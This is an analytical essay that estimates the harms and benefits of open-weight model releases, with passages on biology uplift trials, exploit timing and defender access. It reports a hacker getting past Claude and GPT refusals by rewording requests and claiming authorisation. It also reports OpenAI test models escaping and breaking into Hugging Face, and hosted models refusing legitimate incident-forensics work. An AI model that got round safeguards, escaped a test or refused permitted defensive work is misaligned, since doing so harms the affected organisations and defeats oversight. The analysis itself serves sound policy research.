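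The fall of 0.85 points corresponds to at least 71 fewer deaths a month, but the experts estimated the combined effect of several measures, including closed weights and DNA screening. DNA screening would also hinder an attacker who uses an open model, so closed weights may account for much less than 71. Their share can't be calculated from the published figures.

Greenblatt's baseline may also be too optimistic about closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models vary hugely in how they refuse dangerous biology requests, and that a handful of highly capable closed models have the strongest safeguards. If an attacker could get equivalent help from a closed model with weaker safeguards, a month of open weights would add fewer than 8,300 deaths.

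### What happened when novices tried laboratory work

Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates, both from 2025, assume AI that can give practical help to people with little training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models of that time could give such help. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

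Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

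Righetti's scenario requires a randomised trial to show that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. In the trial of mid-2025 models, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. But the 95% interval extends to a success rate 2.62 times as high as without AI, which would be 17.3%, or nearly 11 points more. The trial is therefore evidence that these models fell short of the scenario, though it does not quite rule it out. Its tasks were also simpler than the whole process, so even a ten-point gain on them would not have met Righetti's condition.

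Righetti and Greenblatt estimate the harm if AI can help amateurs. The trial tested whether it could, so its result does not contradict their estimates. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has this capability should multiply the monthly figure by 0.3, which reduces Greenblatt's 8,300 to about 2,500.

### Why newer models may help more

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most failed for lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

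Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit, but they did not run a trial to test this. AI already helped much more in a study without laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

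A trial can also underestimate what people will eventually do with a model. METR (2026) notes that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that it can take months for others to build useful tools around a new model. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate real-world effects.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests between them. The provider of a closed model can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. METR's proposal does not cover releases that cannot be rolled back, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the evidence before publishing. That is a demanding requirement, because this trial took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million.

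### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

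Experts had made the opposite mistake about written tests. Most participants in the institute's earlier study did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts have thus underestimated what AI knows and overestimated how much that knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory.

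The 1.5% figure is hard to use today because AI has met the condition attached to it, yet the people Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 still put the risk for 2028 at only 0.3%. Those who answered again after seeing the trial results lowered their median to 0.2%. The comparison is rough because this group differed from the earlier experts and answered a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. It still suggests that passing a written test adds much less to the risk than the 1.2 percentage points the earlier experts estimated.

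The forecasters would give more weight to laboratory results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it, the median forecast would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Assuming 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that increase amounts to about 33 more expected deaths a month.

### A monthly figure for Model X

Righetti's method of multiplying stages also works for Model X. Suppose that 20 groups a month would start using it and that each would produce ten working attacks, as in the specification. If one working attack in twenty causes serious damage, averaging $500,000, the monthly harm is:

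**20 × 10 × 1/20 × $500,000 = $5 million**

These inputs are invented, like the total, but a reviewer can look for evidence on each of them. Security companies may know what a typical attack costs, and police records may show how many groups are active. Breaking up the figure also shows where it is weakest. If there could be anywhere from 5 to 80 active groups, the monthly harm could be from $1.25 million to $20 million. A reviewer should use the average over that range rather than the most likely value, for the same reason that the average wait mattered more than the median.

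The $5 million also leaves out any improvement in defences.

### Benefits depend on a counterfactual too

A release benefits legitimate users only to the extent that they could not have done the same work without it. If another open model will serve them equally well in two months, the release gives them two months of benefit, and if one already does, it gives them nothing new. Developers do not always apply this test to both the harm and the benefit of a release.

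The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, rates the risk of the company's first open-weight model, Beam, as "Limited" because Beam does not materially expand threats compared with similar open models. It also argues that open weights let researchers inspect models, find their vulnerabilities and make them safer. But researchers can already do much of this with those similar models, so Beam mainly brings forward the benefits that earlier models could not provide.

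Competition is one of the benefits. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, note that Reflection AI's Beam gives more choice to Western companies and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. But many American companies have been adopting Chinese open models because they cost less, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. For these companies, Beam's advantage would be finishing a task with fewer tokens.

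Reflection AI released Beam on 16 October, the day after Meta released Muse Spark Open, a larger American open-weight model. A government that needed a capable American model would therefore have lost very little if Reflection AI had waited a month. A company for which Beam was cheaper to run would have lost a month of savings. If Beam saved 500 companies $2,000 a month each (invented figures), waiting would cost them $1 million a month.

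Research access is worth most where closed models refuse to help. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's test of a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. An expert gave the best of those answers 85%. But Claude Opus 5, which is also closed, answered too and scored 75%. The test shows that over-refusal happens, but one question and one grader are little evidence of how often. Another open model would have helped with this question only if it improved on the answer that scored 85%.

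The privacy benefit of an open model also depends on what is already available. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company gains a great deal from its first good open model. A later release adds only its improvement over the model the hospital already runs, though that improvement may still be large if the new model can do a task the old one could not, such as reading scans reliably.

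For Model X, suppose 2,000 organisations need to test their own software privately and would each gain $1,000 a month by using it instead of the best current open model. The monthly benefit is $2 million, which leaves a net harm of $3 million for each month the release brings the capability forward. The reviewer should also count any savings to users who could pay for a closed model but would spend less with an open one.

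### Could open weights reduce a larger risk?

Greenblatt does not think ordinary benefits would justify 100,000 deaths a year. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or about $8 billion to $83 billion a month. To offset that cost, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service, and Greenblatt doubts that they would.

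Yet Greenblatt concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce a much larger danger later on. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at about 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across all outcomes. With open weights, safety researchers outside the leading companies could retrain models freely, study versions that do not refuse requests and examine their internal workings. The public would also see more clearly what AI can do, which might lead governments to act sooner.

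The argument holds even if the effect is tiny. A 20 per cent risk to eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, so cutting this risk by one part in 16,000 would offset the harm from a year of open weights, and cutting it by one part in about 190,000 would offset the harm from a month.

The argument's main weakness is that nobody can measure an effect so small or even be sure of its direction. Open weights also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which Greenblatt considers probably harmful on balance. If that help raised the risk by one part in 16,000 more than safety research lowered it, publishing would cause twice as many deaths as the biological estimate alone.

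Because the deaths are likely and the benefit is uncertain, Greenblatt would not campaign for such releases, and thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it made one without an impartial outside decision. But Greenblatt thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them either. Developers should in any case test for biological risks, remove virology from the training data and support DNA screening.

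The conclusion would change if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, since open weights would then add much less. It would also change for more capable models. Greenblatt expects open release to be harmful once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or can copy itself and survive without human help.

One commenter replied that Greenblatt overestimated how much safety researchers use the largest open models. Researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and worked mostly with much smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Developers could therefore publish small models and keep large ones closed, which would preserve most of the research benefit. Small models will also take longer to become dangerous, and developers can remove biology from their training data without losing many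 customers.

The reply was that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters and will use larger ones as the tools improve, though it included an admission that further open releases might hardly matter. Cost may partly explain the preference for smaller models, because running Kimi K3 for a month on rented chips costs about $46,000, which is a lot for a small academic group.

The commenter's point is strong for a decision about timing. If few safety researchers would use a large model in its first months, releasing it earlier benefits them little, even if open weights are valuable overall. The reviewer can check this by asking how many research groups have the equipment to run the model and what they would do with it that they cannot do with existing open models. Greenblatt's argument applies to the months when researchers would be using the model.

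## Whether an early month adds harm or only moves it

The $40 million estimate for Model X is eight early months multiplied by $5 million of harm per month. This is right only if the misuse in those months adds to the misuse that would have happened anyway. If publishing early also makes defenders finish their work early, some of the harm would have happened anyway and only happens sooner.

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous capability in month 0. The capability becomes widely available in month 4 if one developer releases its open model, and otherwise in month 7, when another developer releases one. Exposure is the time during which the capability is widely available and the weakness it exploits is still there. How much exposure the month-4 release adds depends on what makes defenders start work on a fix.

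### What starts the work

Some weaknesses are permanent. If the maker of a cheap internet camera has gone out of business, nobody will update the cameras it sold. If a release makes a capability available three months early, exposure starts three months sooner and never ends, so the release adds all three months. The short formula, H = r × A, assumes weaknesses of this kind.

Some fixes are scheduled for a date that the release does not affect. A bank may already have a contract to replace its old software, or defenders may have started work when they saw the closed model. The release then adds exposure only in the early months that fall before the fix.

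A reactive fix starts only once the capability is widely available, perhaps because managers won't pay for it until attacks begin. If the fix takes six months, the world is exposed from month 4 to month 10 with the release and from month 7 to month 13 without it. Exposure lasts six months either way, so the release brings the harm forward but adds little to it.

The longer formula from the first section works for a scheduled fix, because the monthly risk r(t) drops to zero on the date of the fix. It doesn't work for a reactive fix, because the risk in a given month then depends on when the capability arrived. In that case, the reviewer has to subtract the total harm without the release from the total harm with it.

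Writers on existential risk have studied the same question on a larger scale. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that the value of advancing progress by a year depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) argues that faster progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe, partly because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A later version of that paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says of risks from dangerous experiments that "an acceleration that only pulls forward their date leaves cumulative risk unchanged".

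That reasoning resembles the case of a reactive fix, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result covers speeding up all technologies together. Publishing weights gives attackers a tool sooner but doesn't make hospitals install updates faster. To apply the result to a release, a reviewer therefore needs separate evidence that defences would speed up too.

### A fix on a set date

With a scheduled fix, the release has these effects in the example:

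| Fix ready | Exposure with the release | Exposure without it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 2 months | None | 2 months |
| Month 9 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Month 24 | 20 months | 17 months | 3 months |

The release adds no exposure if a fix is ready by month 4, and three months of exposure if the fix arrives any time after month 7.

In the last row, the release lengthens exposure from 17 months to 20. If every month is equally harmful, this adds 50% more harm than going from none to two, although it looks like a smaller change. The long exposure in that row is mostly a reason to speed up the fix. Having the fix ready in month 9 instead of month 24 would cut exposure by 15 months, even with the release.

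Reviewers who are unsure when the fix will be ready should work out how much the release adds for each possible date, then average the results. If the fix is equally likely to be ready in month 4 or month 24, the release adds nothing in the first case and three months in the second, or 1.5 months on average. Using the average date, month 14, would wrongly give three months.

For Model X, the weakness is the delay between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. Suppose software makers will eliminate that delay within a year of the release date, whatever Model X's developer does. Under the estimate with two rivals and a 20% chance that neither publishes, the release then adds 4.9 months of exposure instead of eight, and about $25 million of harm instead of $40 million. If software makers need only six months, the release adds 3.5 months of exposure and about $18 million of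 harm.

Nearly all of that reduction comes from the unlikely case in which neither rival publishes, because the fix shortens what would otherwise be a long wait. A reviewer who is confident of an early fix can therefore spend less time investigating what might stop both rivals from publishing.

Defences usually improve gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, assumes that the danger from existing systems falls as safety research accumulates. In its calibration, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%. That figure is for catastrophic failure or loss of control, so it is not evidence about software attacks. But if the monthly harm from Model X fell at the same rate, by about 8% a month, the added harm would be roughly $20 million.

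### Adaptation buffers and preparation time

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that nobody can keep a fixed level of capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once one developer has reached it. Toner therefore recommends using the time before it spreads, the adaptation buffer, to prepare. Toner's examples, offered as illustrations rather than expert recommendations, are training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best available models into security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

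In the example, the buffer is four months with the release and seven without it. Toner suggests lengthening buffers by delaying wide availability and by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they appear. The two measures can reduce exposure by the same amount. If a fix takes nine months and work starts in month 0, a release in month 4 leads to five months of exposure. Postponing the release to month 7 would cut that to two months, and so would a forecast that let defenders start three months earlier.

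AISI makes a similar case for what it calls preparation time, the period when defenders can use the most capable closed models before equally capable open ones arrive. In July 2026, it estimated this period at four to seven months, which is too short for a fix that takes nine months.

Both arguments depend on defenders starting work because of what a closed model can do, and some clearly have. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to the model, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. No open model was yet as good at finding such bugs.

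But Mozilla had the model itself, so its record is weak evidence about defenders who only heard about it. Defenders also have to get their fixes to users. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks the technology favours defenders if they can produce and distribute patches quickly. In September the programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, called deployment the hard part that remains.

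Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or that essential changes may be too difficult. The buffer could also end without a new release if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### The argument for early warnings

Some people who favour continuous open releases think defenders will waste the buffer, because companies and governments often ignore a danger until somebody gets hurt. They expect that if criminals misuse a moderately capable model now, the damage will be limited and defences will improve before a much more dangerous model arrives. If the best models stay closed, their abilities can grow for years with few outsiders testing them, and the first serious incident may be far worse.

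This argument requires only that defenders work faster once attackers have the capability, not that they do nothing beforehand. Suppose a fix takes 12 units of work, and defenders complete one unit a month before the capability is widely available and three a month afterwards. If an open-weight release makes it widely available at month 4, defenders have done four units by then and need another 2.7 months to finish. Without the release, it becomes widely available at month 7, when they have done seven units and need another 1.7 months. The release makes the capability available three months sooner but adds only one month of exposure, and the fix is ready two months sooner.

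As long as defenders would still be unfinished when the substitute arrived, the general rule is:

**added exposure = months advanced × (pace before wide availability ÷ pace after it)**

The ratio is zero if the fix is purely reactive and one if wide availability doesn't change how fast work on the fix proceeds. Most real defences probably fall in between.

A release can reduce total harm if attacks that started later would be worse. Suppose a fix takes six months, and work on it begins only when attacks do. With the release, attacks start in month 4 and cause $5 million of damage a month. Without it, they start in month 7, when attackers have better tools, and cause $8 million a month. Total damage is $30 million with the release and $48 million without it, so releasing early prevents $18 million of damage.

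The argument works best for harms that are frequent, visible and individually small, and it does not work for engineered epidemics. At the previous section's one-in-3,600 monthly chance of an epidemic, three early months would almost certainly pass without an attack and so provide no warning. If an attack did happen, the warning would come only from the catastrophe itself.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the related argument that AI researchers can avoid later surprises by extracting as much capability as possible from existing systems. The essay argues that the downsides are much greater than they appear and that a merely plausible benefit does not justify them. It is fair to hold the early-warning argument to the same standard, since the harm from early misuse is much more certain than the response to it.

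### Firefox updates before and after GLM-5.3

Epoch AI's study *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) is relevant to both views. In it, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 per attack. The whole project, including preliminary experiments, cost more than $100,000. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing.

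Defenders had warning before GLM-5.3 came out, because Anthropic had reported by June that Mythos Preview, a closed model, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which shortens the time an attacker has, though Ament and colleagues warn that a week may still be too long.

If Mozilla and Google switched to weekly updates because of what closed models could do, their decision supports the case for a buffer. If they switched only because attackers were using open models, it supports the early-warning argument.

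A broader test would measure how long users of many programs waited for security fixes in three periods: before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, from then until GLM-5.3 came out in August, and after that. If waits began to fall in the second period, that would suggest the closed model was enough to make defenders speed up, while a fall that began only in the third would suggest they had waited for wide availability. But large organisations are slow, and an improvement in October may come from a budget approved in May, so the dates of decisions are better evidence than the dates of results. Researchers should also compare organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with those that did not, because early access provides a better tool as well as a warning.

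The Firefox study also shows that a warning can come from researchers, without a criminal attack. Ament and colleagues reported a previously unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the Firefox release of 27 October. They used an open model, but testers with access to a closed one might have found the flaw sooner. A reviewer should credit an open release only with warnings that tests of closed models would not have produced.

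Public statements are harder to interpret. In August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies were trying to use a buffer, but incidents may have prompted them to do so, since the letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI, including the July break-in at Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The models in the Hugging Face breach were OpenAI's, however, so even defenders who react only to incidents may not need an open release to prompt them to act.

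### The early switch to new cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped researchers at both companies find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had expected the move to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

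This is strong evidence that a discovery by a closed model can speed up defences without any public attack. But Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses themselves and knew exactly how serious they were, while other organisations have to rely on a general warning. Eight large technology companies, including these two, backed the US government's call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but completing the switch is much harder than supporting it.

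The replacement standards also existed already. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to post-quantum algorithms was already under way. Defenders will take longer when they have to invent a fix after a discovery.

Suppose an open model that can find the same weaknesses comes out at the start of March 2027, and the next one would come out at the start of September. A March release roughly fits the 93-day general lag that Raschka measured, though that lag is only a rough guide here. The March release adds four months of exposure for a company that finishes its switch at the end of June, because the company would have had none if the first such model had come out in September.

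If the same company had kept to a schedule ending in December 2029, it would have been exposed for 34 months with the release and 28 without it. Switching faster therefore removes 30 months of exposure, but it reduces the time added by the release only from six months to four. A hospital that waits years for its suppliers to update their products would still be exposed for the full six extra months.

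### Harm that continues after the fix

Switching to better encryption protects only what people send afterwards. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, someone who has recorded old traffic could still decrypt it in 2030, even if every company has switched by then. A release that makes this capability available some months sooner brings the decryption forward by the same number of months. The damage depends on how long the contents stay sensitive, which may be decades for a medical history but only minutes for a one-time login code.

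A thief could also use stolen passwords long after a browser update had fixed the flaw that exposed them. Ament and colleagues note that an attack like theirs could take passwords saved in a browser. The reviewer should count the later losses towards the month of the theft, just as deaths in the previous section count towards the month of access that led to them.

If attackers steal the most valuable data first, however, each further month of exposure does less damage. Suppose they could steal $20 million worth of data in total and took half of what remained each month. Two months of exposure would cost $15 million, and five months about $19.4 million.

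Monthly risk can also rise as attackers learn. The later attacks in the Firefox study were cheap because the preliminary work was already done. The criminal group with $50,000 in the earlier Model X discussion could not have paid for the whole project, but it could afford about fifty attacks if somebody shared a working setup. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

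Suppose damage is $1 million in the first month of exposure and rises by $1 million each month until it reaches $5 million. The same release in month 4 instead of month 7 then has very different effects depending on the pattern of harm:

| Fix ready | Added harm at a constant $5 million a month | Added harm if attackers learn | Added harm if data runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | $10 million | $3 million | $15 million |
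| Month 9 | $15 million | $12 million | $4.4 million |
| Month 24 | $15 million | $15 million | Almost none |

If data runs out, the release does the most damage when, without it, the fix would have arrived before any open model. If attackers learn, an early fix stops them while they are still inexperienced, but a late fix gives them time to become fully effective with or without the release. Each of the three added months then costs the full $5 million. So a slow start by attackers is no reason to lower the estimate for a permanent weakness.

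The learning column is also calculated as if attackers start with no experience. If they have already practised on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and those skills carry over to Model X, the damage in the first month may be close to $5 million.

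## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

The eight-month estimate for Model X applies to a small group with basic security skills, $1,000 and a rented server. The wait for a substitute would differ for others. An intelligence agency might steal equivalent weights or finish its own model in two months, while a company with no AI staff might wait eighteen months.

A single figure for the delay is most misleading when harm and benefit go to different groups. In the earlier example, Model X caused $5 million of damage a month and gave 2,000 organisations $2 million of benefit a month, for a net harm of $24 million over eight months. That total is correct only if the organisations would also have waited eight months for a similar model. If they would have waited eighteen months, their benefit is $36 million and the net harm is $4 million. If a closed provider would have approved them for a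 similar model after two months, their benefit is $4 million and the net harm is $36 million.

### What release adds to each group

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Skilled attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes even when a developer withholds its model. Casual attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems. Each group has its own arrival rate λ, which works like the rates for Model X's rivals but is measured per year.

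The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is therefore e^(−λt). Publishing the weights removes that chance, so it makes the group e^(−λt) more likely to have the capability. Multiplying by q, the usefulness of the capability to that group, gives:

**capability added by date t = q × e^(−λt)**

Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5 a year, and the capability is equally useful to both (q = 1). Attackers then wait an average of five years for a substitute, and defenders eight months. One year after release, the share of attackers with the capability is higher by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, than it would have been without release. For defenders the increase is only e^(−1.5), or 0.22, because most of them would have found a substitute by then anyway. If the rates are swapped, the increase is 0.82 for defenders and 0.22 for attackers.

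| Attackers' rate and usefulness | Defenders' rate and usefulness | Added to attackers after a year | Added to defenders after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, q = 1 | 1.5, q = 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 1.5, q = 1 | 0.2, q = 1 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 2, q = 5 | 0.5, q = 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0.95, q = 1.1 | 0.70, q = 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In the third row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet release still helps attackers more because the capability is five times as useful to them. In the last row, which is Commey's illustrative baseline, release helps attackers more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that. A reviewer could reach either conclusion by choosing a convenient date. Summing the formula over all dates avoids this choice and gives q/λ, the usefulness multiplied by the time advanced.

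These numbers measure capability, so a reviewer still has to estimate how much damage attackers do with each unit of it and how much defenders prevent.

### When withholding leaves skilled attackers ahead

If the developer withholds the model, each group has the capability from the day it finds a substitute. Commey measures how long each group has it, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate ρ. Having the capability from time T onwards is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. With a constant arrival rate, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so a group's expected discounted time with the capability is:

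**λ ÷ [ρ × (λ + ρ)]**

A group's expected discounted time with the capability always rises with λ, the rate at which it finds a substitute for the withheld model. Withholding therefore gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers' rate is higher, whatever the discount rate. With Commey's baseline rates and a discount rate of 0.35, attackers get about 2.1 discounted years and defenders 1.9, though defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

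Attackers being ahead does not by itself justify release, because in the baseline withholding still makes skilled attackers wait more than a year on average and keeps casual attackers out. The argument for release is stronger if a state adversary already has an equivalent model, because withholding then does not deprive that adversary of anything. Suppose release would help defenders prevent $3 million of damage a year and bring $1 million a year in other benefits, but casual attackers would do $2 million of extra damage a year. The net gain of $2 million a year is worth about $5.7 million today at Commey's discount rate. Release is then worthwhile unless the expected cost of being unable to recall the weights exceeds that amount.

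In its first months, limits on access to Claude Mythos Preview delayed some groups more than others. Anthropic gave roughly 200 organisations access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access without permission on the day Anthropic announced the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation but lost it in June after a US export order.

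Two anecdotes are not enough to establish an arrival rate. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the forum users were not using Mythos for cybersecurity. Anthropic was investigating whether they had gained access through a supplier's systems. A developer can shut off that kind of access but cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

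A developer can also give defenders earlier access to a model without releasing it publicly. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks users' identities before giving them more permissive models, has grown to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). A public release adds less for defenders as such a programme covers more of them.

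### Casual attackers

Commey assumes that casual attackers have almost no substitutes while a model is withheld, because they don't steal weights or train their own models. With λ near zero, e^(−λt) stays near 1 and release adds almost the full q. Even if λ were 0.05 a year, a casual attacker would have a 95% chance of still lacking the capability after one year and an 86% chance after three. Each may do little damage, but there may be a great many of them.

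Evidence from 2026 suggests that release could add less than this, for two reasons. One is that novices may not find the capability very useful. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that people with little skill got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts, and that the tools mainly saved time for people who could already program. Their main analysis stops in January 2026. In later posts they saw much wider use of Claude, but still mostly for ordinary programming. Forum posts are also weak evidence about organised gangs and about people who succeed and keep quiet.

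The other reason is that some casual attackers can already use closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker careless enough to edit a résumé on the server used for the attacks. This person broke into at least 14 companies using vague prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each one by rewording the request and claiming to be authorised.

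A year after release, a group that has no substitutes and gets a fifth of the model's full usefulness has gained 0.20 from the release. A group that gets the full usefulness but would otherwise have waited eight months on average for a substitute has gained 0.22. The figures are close, but a model that is easier to use would raise the first, and better filters on closed models would raise the second. Model X is meant to need no human help after the first instructions, so a reviewer should not assume that novices would find it as useless as the tools in the forum posts.

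### Four policies compared

Commey uses these groups to compare four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer offers the model only as a hosted service or to approved users.
- **Defender-first release:** selected defenders get the model before the public does.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with the model trained to refuse harmful requests.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once with few such safeguards.

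Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms and a one-time penalty for losses that cannot be undone. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards on open weights. The safeguards still deter some casual attackers, but they also make the model less useful to defenders.

Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, and repeated the calculation with narrower and wider ranges.

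| Policy | Share of cases where it scores best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% in the first row is the share of cases in which safeguarded open weights are the best policy, not the probability that they are. Commey spread the cases evenly, but nobody has evidence that they are equally likely. With the narrower ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of cases, less than a quarter of its share with the wider ones.

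The shares also count narrow and large wins equally. Defender-first release wins 642 cases, but 118 of those wins are by less than 0.01, compared with a median winning margin of 0.227 across all cases. The option that wins most often may not be the best choice for a particular release. At Commey's baseline, defender-first release narrowly beats safeguarded open weights.

The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access rise. How quickly skilled attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders, has a smaller effect, and the share falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. A reviewer who studies only who is delayed would therefore miss much of what determines the ranking.

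Some of the ranges are also open to dispute. In Commey's main range, safeguards deter between 30% and 85% of casual misuse. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards on hosted models frustrate novices, because providers keep closing the loopholes and most tricks work for only a few days. But forum users have responded by sharing tricks for open models, and those tricks keep working indefinitely. Safeguards on open weights may therefore deter close to 30% of casual misuse, or even less, which would weaken the case for releasing open weights with safeguards.

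Some users take longer than others to start using a model after its weights are published. When Commey added set-up delays to the baseline, immediate safeguarded release beat defender-first release only if defenders put the model to use sooner than skilled attackers did. Set-up time also reduces the benefit of releasing Model X. If the organisations that would have waited 18 months for a substitute needed six months to start using Model X, release would bring their use forward by about 13 months instead of 18. Their benefit would fall from $36 million to about $26 million.

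### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems between 9 and 13 July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, for the test, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct an intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands and malicious code. The disclosure did not name the models, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that a later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

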